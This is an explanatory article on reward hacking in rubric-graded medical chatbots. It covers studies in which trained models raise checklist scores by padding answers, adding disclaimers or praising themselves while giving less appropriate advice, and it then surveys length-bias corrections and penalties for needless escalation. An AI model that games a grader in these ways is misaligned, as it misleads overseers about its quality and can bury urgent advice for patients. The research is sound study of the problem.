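A model can also learn to appeal to a grader's own preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on HealthBench and raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4. When they added a bonus for answers containing self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

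### A good grader with a bad checklist

Using a better grader solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare answers from the original model and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. These models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklists, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't.

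The judges' ratings without a checklist, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. They made more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. On the judges' scale, a correctness score of 5 meant one or two errors and a 3 meant three or four.

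The judges' instructions probably explain part of the 78.4%. Judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medicine, but it favours the original model. Lay users, who can't recognise the errors, might well have preferred the longer answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the balance of the checklists, in which about 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something and 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding a fault. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. Over training, the share of points earned for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, because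 the team didn't train a model on rebalanced checklists.

Scores rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. The original model earned 25.6% of the points for these and the trained model earned 60.4%, but the trained model's overall safety rating was slightly lower.

HealthBench is better balanced, giving 22.5% of its points for correctness and avoiding faults. When the team ran the same comparison on HealthBench conversations, the conflict was milder. Among conversations with a clear verdict, the trained model did better on the checklist in 68%, while judges without a checklist preferred the original in 57%. The overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. But the model had trained on RubricHub's checklists, so this doesn't show what training on HealthBench would do. HealthBench also gives 18.6% of its points for safety disclaimers,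 more than twice their share in RubricHub.

### "My baby has a fever"

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a larger drop. It trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on RubricHub's medical questions with an additive reward, then scored the answers on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria for each conversation, which developers usually publish. Appropriateness is the score on the 34 criteria that physicians agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. Training didn't use these 34 criteria.

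Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell by more than half, from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps, so stopping training a little sooner would not have prevented the drop.

One test conversation consists of the five words "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, which is several pages, and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires advice that is urgent enough, but not alarmist or so wordy that the parent might miss the instruction to seek care. The other requires the chatbot either to find out what it needs to know or to explain what to do in each likely situation.

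Two AI judges that were not given a checklist also preferred the untrained model in medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

The obvious suspect is length, since the trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. To test this, the paper halved the maximum length during training. It also tried several other ways of turning the same checklists into a reward:

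| Training reward | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same sum, with half the maximum length | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

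Answers became 42% shorter under the lower limit, but their appropriateness barely changed. The limit did not change the model's incentive, since each easy item still earned its points and the key decision was worth no more than before.

The paper concludes that length isn't the cause. The comparison with the grouped criteria supports this, because the answers produced with the grouped criteria were over 50% longer than the shortened ones and clearly more appropriate. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the original model's, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training didn't lengthen answers at all.

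Another experiment in the paper comes closer to avoiding the problem. The main runs left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a strong penalty, answers averaged 4,100 characters and appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage rose only a third as much as usual, to 28.4. The paper describes this as stopping the model from learning, which is mostly accurate. A weaker penalty didn't restore appropriateness.

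Changing the scoring didn't help either. The paper tripled the weight of the criteria it classed as critical, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and took points away for needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than with the original weights.

### Criteria that must hold together

What did help was to stop paying for each criterion separately. The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups and gives an answer a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

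$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is their total points. The factor $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, so a single 0 makes the whole product 0.

In the invented fever checklist, suppose one group contains the urgent-care advice and the reminders about drinks and clothing, worth 20 points together. The long answer that leaves out the urgent-care advice earns none of the 20 points, even if it adds more advice about drinks, and its score falls from 0.67 to 0.33. But the two-sentence answer also falls, from 0.33 to 0, because it omits the drinks and clothing. Grouping therefore lowers the scores of short answers as well as those that miss a decision, which may be one reason the answers stayed so long.

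ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. In the editing test, recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric but did not lower it under the sum.

Together, these changes raised appropriateness to 36.8. Most of the gain came from grouping the original criteria without rewording them, which reached 34.9 on its own. The remaining difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. A single overall score for the whole checklist did just as well as ProRubric, so how the criteria are grouped seems to matter less than no longer rewarding each item separately. In the fever conversation, the ProRubric model met both physicians' criteria in 5,277 characters, which is still a lot for a worried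 parent to read.

All of these methods stayed far below the untrained model's 54.1. According to the paper, this is because ProRubric still adds up the points from different groups, so extra material still earns points. The untrained model isn't ideal either, because its cautious answers met few of the detailed requirements. Judges without a checklist disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model in two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained one in 80%.

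Another result in the paper suggests that optimising hard against the checklists causes more of the problem than the checklists themselves. It comes from a model trained to imitate existing answers, each of which was the best of six according to its checklist. That model's appropriateness score was 66.3, well above the untrained model's, and its overall HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. However, its score on multiple-choice medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

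### How far the results carry over

The two studies' explanations, missing penalties and additive scoring, could both be right. Changing only the scoring recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so scoring matters, but faults that no criterion covers could explain much of the rest. In the paper, adding one criterion to every checklist, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the reader, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with additive scoring and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. This is encouraging, though the new criterion covers much the same qualities as the test.

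*ClinAlign* (2026) reports better results after doctors checked and corrected its rubrics. The trained models handled triage and escalation more consistently and exploited vague criteria less. But the medical gains it reports are on HealthBench, a checklist-based benchmark, and the other two studies found higher checklist scores alongside worse answers.

Both of those studies used small models and RubricHub's automatic checklists, so they are weaker evidence about physicians' checklists in a commercial chatbot. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave shorter answers and scored higher on HealthBench, so a better score doesn't require a longer answer.

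AI judges also produced nearly all of the figures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which measured appropriateness, agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the measured fall in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. It was about 8 points instead of 28 when the judge was a model from the same family as the training grader.

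### Buried warnings and needless ones

Burying an urgent message and exaggerating a minor risk are different faults, and fixing one can make the other worse. A chatbot that learns to put "seek emergency care" in its first sentence helps a parent whose newborn has a fever. But the same habit would make its answer to the 30-year-old with a week of mild headaches frightening as well as tedious.

There is much better evidence that answers bury important messages. In one answer printed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. Cases in which one judge found that an answer met a physicians' criterion but a stricter judge disagreed also rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after. The paper suggests that the key decision was often still in the answer but hard to find.

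There are only hints of needless alarm. The additive reward did not penalize recommending an unnecessary high-risk test, and safety disclaimers increased in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. But an incentive to recommend tests doesn't show that the trained model recommended more of them, and "consult a healthcare provider" is mild advice. The fever answer is also ambiguous, because the criterion it failed covers alarmism, urgency and wordiness together. The judge gave a single verdict, so the answer may have failed for its length alone. Neither study counted how often the model told people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

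A physician could guard against needless alarm by adding a criterion to the headache checklist, such as "says that a serious cause is very unlikely". But this might be one criterion among thirty, and with additive scoring a chatbot could leave out the reassurance and make up the lost points by naming an aneurysm.

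## How can the bias be corrected?

Developers have several easy ways to stop rewarding length, and these usually make chatbots' answers shorter. Needless alarm is harder to remove, because software can count the characters in an answer but can't easily distinguish justified warnings from unjustified ones.

A correction for length can change the comparisons a reward model learns from, the scores that model gives, the chatbot's training, or the test that ranks finished chatbots.

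### Changing what the reward model learns

The simplest correction is to discard some comparisons. In the Stack Exchange data, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. From 1,000 such pairs, a developer could keep all 404 in which the shorter answer won and only 404 of the 596 in which the longer one did. Length would then no longer predict the winner, but the developer would lose about a fifth of the data, including pairs in which the longer answer won because it was better.

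Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use a gentler version. They set the new share of pairs in which the longer answer won to

$$\hat f^{+} = \frac{e^{f^{+}/\tau}}{e^{f^{+}/\tau} + e^{f^{-}/\tau}}$$

Here $f^{+}$ and $f^{-}$ are the original shares of pairs won by the longer and the shorter answer, and τ is a setting that the developer chooses. At τ = 1, the longer answer's share in the Stack Exchange data would fall from 59.6% to 54.8%. Larger values of τ bring it closer to half. Below about 0.5, the formula makes the imbalance worse, and at 0.1 the longer answer would win 87% of the pairs.

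Developers can correct for length bias without discarding any data by adding a length term to the reward model's training formula. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time. An ordinary reward model fits these choices by scoring the longer answer 0.3 higher. If the formula gives the longer answer a 0.3 bonus during training, the model can fit the same choices while scoring the two answers equally. The developer then leaves out the bonus when using the scores.

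Zhang and colleagues use a similar-looking method, but they subtract a length penalty both in training and when they use the scores. A flexible enough reward model could cancel the penalty by raising its raw scores for long answers by the same amount. Their main result is that chatbots trained on a well-chosen 30% of the data can beat chatbots trained on all of it. That result comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show whether the length penalty helped.

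Some reward models from 2023 and 2024 had two outputs, or "heads", one trained on quality and the other on length. After training, the developer kept only the quality head. *CoLD* (2025) applies the idea to reward models that grade each step of a mathematical solution. It trains a quality model together with a second model that estimates the length bias, so that the quality scores have little correlation with length and the bias estimates have a strong one. The paper warns that these correlation targets alone could produce a quality model that ignores correctness, since random scores are also uncorrelated with length. In medicine, if longer answers really are somewhat better, a score with no correlation to length also undervalues them.

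Another way to teach a reward model that length doesn't matter is to train it on ties, which are comparisons where neither answer is better. The training penalty for a tie is the average of the penalties for either answer winning. With a score gap of 0.8, as in the headache example, those penalties are 0.37 and 1.17, so the tie's penalty is 0.77. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, so training on a tie between a long and a short answer pulls their scores together.

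Earlier methods built large numbers of such ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead selects from a fixed pool the ties that most influence how much the model relies on irrelevant features. It also cites work by Moya and colleagues showing that training on ties makes DPO rely less on such features overall. In their rewritten pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues marked the padded answer as the loser rather than calling the pair a tie.

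Marking two answers as a tie works when they differ only in a feature that should never affect the score. Length is close to being such a feature, but alarm isn't, because someone with headaches and new weakness in one arm is better served by an urgent answer than a calm one. A developer who marked urgent and calm answers as ties would teach the reward model that it makes no difference whether a warning is warranted.

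Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep every comparison but change how much each one counts. They estimate how giving a comparison more weight would change the reward model's errors on a benchmark, calculate the weights that should produce the change they want, and retrain the model with those weights.

Their benchmark, RM-Bench, has a right and a wrong answer to each question, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The more elaborate answer is right in "easy" pairs and wrong in "hard" ones. Before the change, the reward model chose correctly in 87.6% of easy pairs and 42.4% of hard ones, so in hard pairs it usually preferred the more elaborate wrong answer. Afterwards it scored 73.6% and 56.6%. The gain on hard pairs nearly equalled the loss on easy ones, and overall accuracy barely changed.

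A version with more detailed targets lost less on easy pairs (5.6 points) and still gained 10.2 points on hard ones, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, a more general test. The first version's accuracy also collapsed on safety-related questions that a chatbot should answer, which would matter in health. Wang and colleagues were able to trace most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs because each weight belongs to a particular comparison.

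### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer who already has a reward model can adjust its scores without retraining it. Shinoda and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- A fixed penalty takes 0.001 off the score for every character.
- A regression estimates how scores usually vary with length and subtracts that pattern.
- Their own method finds the artificial neurons inside the reward model that respond most strongly to length, bold text, exclamation marks and similar features. It then fixes each of those neurons at its median value, so that it no longer responds to the answer.

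The table shows results for the reward model FsfairX. The last column gives the average length of answers from the chatbot Llama-3-8B after DPO training on pairs that the corrected reward model labelled.

| Correction | Correct on easy pairs | Correct on hard pairs | Correct overall | Chatbot's answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 2,368 |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 1,881 |
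| Regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% | 1,929 |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 2,345 |

The regression overcorrected, turning the reward model's bias toward elaborate answers into a bias against them. The model was more accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was. The crude fixed penalty had the best overall accuracy.

Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron edit as a way to avoid trade-offs. It avoided them in this model largely because it had very little effect. It changed about 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons, and accuracy on hard pairs fell slightly. It did reverse the scores in the autumn-leaves example, so the short correct answer scored higher. In a smaller reward model, where it changed more neurons, accuracy on hard pairs rose by about two points.

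The fixed penalty lowered the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers from 49.7% to 46.9%. But GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and AI judges often favour longer answers. After correcting for length, the penalty raised the win rate from 37.8% to 44.0%, a larger gain than either alternative produced. The neuron edit raised it to 39.5%.

*One Bias After Another* also works inside the reward model. For a set of school maths problems, the researchers had a language model write a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded version of it (477 words) and a wrong answer (184 words). Before a reward model computes a score, it represents each answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The average difference between the lists for padded and concise answers gives a direction, $p$, that stands for length. The correction removes whatever part of $h$ lies along that direction:

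$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. None of the five models in the study did this. The oldest usually scored padded correct answers above wrong ones, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was its normal length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often scored padded correct answers below wrong ones.

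Developers had trained these newer models on data selected to remove the preference for long answers. The makers of the Skywork models, three of the five in the study, kept 26 million of 40 million comparisons, according to Wang and colleagues. Adding a length penalty to such a model without first checking whether it favors long or short answers could make the bias worse.

Removing the length direction narrowed the gap for both kinds of model without making them less accurate on concise answers. The method needs little labelled data and no retraining, but it isn't fully reliable. For one model, it raised the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2. It is also easier to apply to maths, where padding doesn't change whether a solution is correct, than to medical answers, where an extra paragraph can change the advice.

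### Rewarding brevity only in good answers

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and reward short answers while they train the chatbot. The chatbot may then learn to write answers that are short but bad. To avoid this, the Chinese company Baichuan trained its medical model Baichuan-M2 with a reward for short answers that applied only once quality was high.

A bonus for short answers can reward bad ones unless it requires a minimum quality. Suppose a grader scores quality from 0 to 1 and adds 0.2 if the answer is short. A short answer that misses a warning sign and scores 0.60 for quality gets 0.80 in total, which beats a long answer that scores 0.75 and gets no bonus. If the bonus applies only when quality is at least 0.7, the bad short answer stays at 0.60, and a short answer with a quality score of 0.75 gets 0.95.

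The method works only as well as the quality score. If a checklist gives points for every hazard an answer names, the calibrated answer about headaches may never reach 0.7. Brevity would then count only after the chatbot had listed the hazards.

### Adjusting the test

Correcting a test doesn't change any chatbot directly, but it changes which one looks best. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores with a simple formula:

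$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians, $c$ is 2.94 × 10⁻⁵. An answer of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the limit, so it loses about 0.07, or 7 points out of 100. On the main HealthBench, $c$ is about twice as large, and the same answer would lose about 14 points.

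OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores before and after the adjustment. These are the figures as the company revised them on 22 September 2026, with average lengths in characters:

| Model | Professional: raw | Adjusted | Length | Main test: raw | Adjusted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 3,818 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 2,313 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 55.7 | 3,389 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 1,930 |
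| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 57.7 | 3,618 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 60.5 | 3,228 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 1,764 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 | 3,185 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 1,760 |

On the main test, GPT-5.6 Terra has the highest raw score and GPT-6 Astra has the highest adjusted score. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra has the highest raw and adjusted scores, and its answers are the shortest of the five models. So among these models, better answers to clinicians didn't need to be longer. The prompts gave the chatbots no details of the penalty, so the chatbots weren't shortening their answers in response to it during the test.

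The penalty discourages padding much more than it discourages mentioning extra hazards. In the car accident checklist, describing whiplash earned 3.0% of the total points. If a chatbot can do that in one 100-character sentence, the penalty at the main test's rate would be only 0.6 points, so the sentence would still be well worth adding.

The formula gives a bonus to answers under 2,000 characters, however little they contain. Taken literally, it would give an empty answer about 12 points on the main test. This is unlikely to matter for chatbots that write 1,700 characters on average, but it would if a developer used the adjusted score as a training reward.

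### When the correction goes too far

Some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a finding by Bu and colleagues that two standard length corrections more than doubled the failure rate in cases that called for length. In health answers, the part most at risk is probably the list of signs that should send the person to hospital. "It's almost certainly nothing" is shorter than the calibrated answer about headaches because it leaves those signs out.

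A correction can also replace one bias with another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B, against a recent reward model, with a penalty of either 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open answers. Its multiple-choice score didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift.

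These penalties were heavy. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 4-point gap means that the higher-scoring answer should win 98% of the time. The reward model was also one of the five in *One Bias After Another*, where several of the newer models already gave longer answers lower scores. A lighter penalty might have done less damage.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose a chatbot's long answers usually include phrases like "very unlikely", while its short ones usually sound certain. The reward gives an answer one point for being long and one for sounding certain, and training follows the exponential formula given earlier, with β = 1.

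| Kind of answer | Before training | After training, with length rewarded | After training, with length ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with doubt | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Long, certain | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Short, with doubt | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Short, certain | 40% | 36% | 58% |

When the reward favours length, 61% of the answers after training sound certain. Removing the points for length raises the figure to 73%, even though the reward for certainty stays the same, because long answers that express doubt no longer earn those points. A penalty for length, which this example doesn't include, would raise the figure further.

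A short, certain answer to the headache question could be "this is nothing" or "go to hospital now". Calibrated reassurance needs words such as "very unlikely" and "unless", but these add length, and a chatbot made to answer briefly could drop them first.

Ordinary tests can miss a faulty correction. Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the trained chatbot goes on to write answers unlike those in the set. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that goes too far or moves the bias elsewhere. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the differences appear in answers outside it.

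The paper surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out the two failures. It recommends optimising at least two chatbots against the corrected reward, then reporting how the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of their answers change. A developer of a health chatbot could also report needless referrals and missed emergencies.

### Short answers that still frighten

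Suppose a chatbot tells the 30-year-old with mild headaches, "This could be a brain tumour. Go to A&E now." That reply is 44 characters long, while a calibrated answer with advice on when to seek help might take 550. On the main HealthBench, the length adjustment would favour the frightening answer by about 3 points out of 100. The fixed penalty that Shinoda and colleagues tested would favour it by about 0.5 points of reward, enough to raise its chance of being preferred from 50% to 62% if the two answers were otherwise evenly matched.

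A length correction lowers the scores of two equally long answers by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. It can reduce alarm only when the alarm comes from extra text, such as a list of rare diseases.

*One Bias After Another* reduced length bias by finding a direction for length inside the reward model and removing it. The method also worked for expressions of doubt and the order of the answers, but it didn't work well for sycophancy, which depends on what the user believes and whether they are right. Alarm is probably closer to sycophancy, because the same sentence about a tumour can be right for one patient and wrong for another. Removing a direction for alarm would also remove the reward for justified warnings.

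### Charging for needless escalation

A more direct remedy is to take points away when a chatbot sends someone to hospital without good reason. Suppose a checklist gives 10 points for sending a patient with an emergency to hospital and deducts $N$ points for sending anyone else. As with the referral threshold, sending someone to hospital then pays only when the chance of an emergency, $p$, is high enough:

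$$p > \frac{N}{N + 10}$$

| Deduction for a needless referral | The chatbot should refer when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% |
| 0.1 points | 1% |
| 0.3 points | 3% |
| 2 points | 17% |
| 10 points | 50% |

If the chatbot loses no points for sending people to hospital needlessly, its best strategy is to send everyone. Deducting equal points for needless referrals and missed emergencies would teach it to keep people at home unless an emergency was more likely than not.

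The deductions that match sensible thresholds are tiny. A 0.1-point deduction on a 30-point checklist is a third of one percent. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, merely rewording an answer changed its score by about three times as much. A chatbot might therefore learn very slowly from the right deduction. Developers could instead grade the urgency of the advice separately, so that points for other content don't outweigh it.

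*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried to lower the reward for needless tests, but not for needless referrals. Deductions didn't help, but failure clauses did. OpenAI also lists "appropriate escalation" among the qualities its physician-written rubrics assess.

On HealthBench Consensus, the part of the test with the criterion against alarmist answers, the five models in the OpenAI card all scored between 95.1 and 95.7 before adjustment. These scores are encouraging, but each combines many criteria, so a model could do badly on the one against alarmist answers and still get a high total. Scores this high also leave little room to show improvement.

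### Stating how likely the danger is

A chatbot could give the odds whenever it names a serious disease, for example "about 1 in 1,000 people with only a headache have a brain tumour". Research on unpacking suggests that such frequencies should make a list of hazards less misleading. But a chatbot will keep stating them after training only if the reward model doesn't give lower scores to answers that include them.

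Reward models may well penalize answers that express uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* added the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models tested significantly preferred wrong answers without the phrase to wrong answers with it. When the correct answer had the phrase, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Removing a direction for doubt reduced this bias in every model. When a model had ranked the plain answers correctly, the corrected model still ranked the direct version above the doubtful one. It ranked the doubtful version higher only when the plain answers had been ranked wrongly. Of the corrections tested, this is the most relevant to calibrated reassurance, though the questions came from general knowledge, reasoning and maths tests rather than conversations with patients.

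Stating a frequency may avoid some of the penalty anyway, because "about 1 in 1,000" is a confident statement about a small risk, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" expresses doubt about the answer. Developers could easily test this by having a reward model score pairs of health answers that differ only in whether they include the odds.

Raghunath and colleagues found that people can accept calm advice if it comes with a reason, but the explanations in that study were about treatment, so the result doesn't show that numbers would work equally well. A developer can also tell the chatbot how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, since Yamin and colleagues found that some models adjusted their referrals closely to a stated ratio. This instruction changes the advice but may not change a frightening tone.

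### Pairing urgent cases with harmless ones

Another proposal is to train and test reward models on matched cases. For example, one user has had mild headaches for a week, and another has the same headaches plus new weakness in one arm. The reward model scores a calm answer and an urgent answer for each user. A model that always scores the urgent answer higher gets every urgent case right and every harmless case wrong, so its overall accuracy is 50%. A model that always scores the calm answer higher also gets 50%, so developers should report the two kinds of case separately, as RM-Bench does with its easy and hard pairs.

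The method in *Patterning in Practice* could in principle use such a benchmark to correct the bias. Wang and colleagues argue that it can target any bias a benchmark can measure, but they tested it only on style. Using it to reduce alarm would require a good set of matched medical cases and a check that improving answers to harmless cases didn't worsen answers to urgent ones. That could easily happen, since their own results showed a trade-off between easy and hard pairs.

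Matched cases also overstate how common emergencies are. If half the training cases are urgent, a chatbot may learn to treat an unclear headache as having a 50% chance of being serious, when the real chance of a tumour is about 0.1%. Developers could correct for this by giving the urgent cases less weight. They could also reward the chatbot for asking about weakness when the user hasn't mentioned it, since the answer would usually show which of the two cases applies.

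### Rating the advice after the outcome

Raters might judge a warning differently if they knew how the illness ended. Liang and colleagues tested this idea on consumer advice, using a simulated judge. Chatbots trained on the judge's ratings were more useful when it saw simulated outcomes before rating than when it rated immediately. For health advice, showing raters the outcome first remains mostly a proposal.

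Ratings based on outcomes would have to count some mistakes more than others. If every outcome counted equally, the ratings would favour reassuring the 1,000 patients with headaches and problems with thinking, because 928 of them had no tumour and only 72 did. The 3% guideline implies that a missed tumour should count 32 times as much as a needless investigation. The 72 missed tumours would then count for 2,304 against 928, and the ratings would favour investigation. For 1,000 people with only a headache, one of whom has a tumour, the same weights favour reassurance by 999 to 32.

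A chatbot company would also have to find out what happened to users after they read its answers. People whose headaches went away have little reason to return and say so, and people who became seriously ill may not return either. The company could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the symptoms had gone, whether they had seen a doctor, what the doctor found, and how much the answer had worried them. A week would be enough for most colds and many headaches, but a slow-growing tumour could take months to become apparent.
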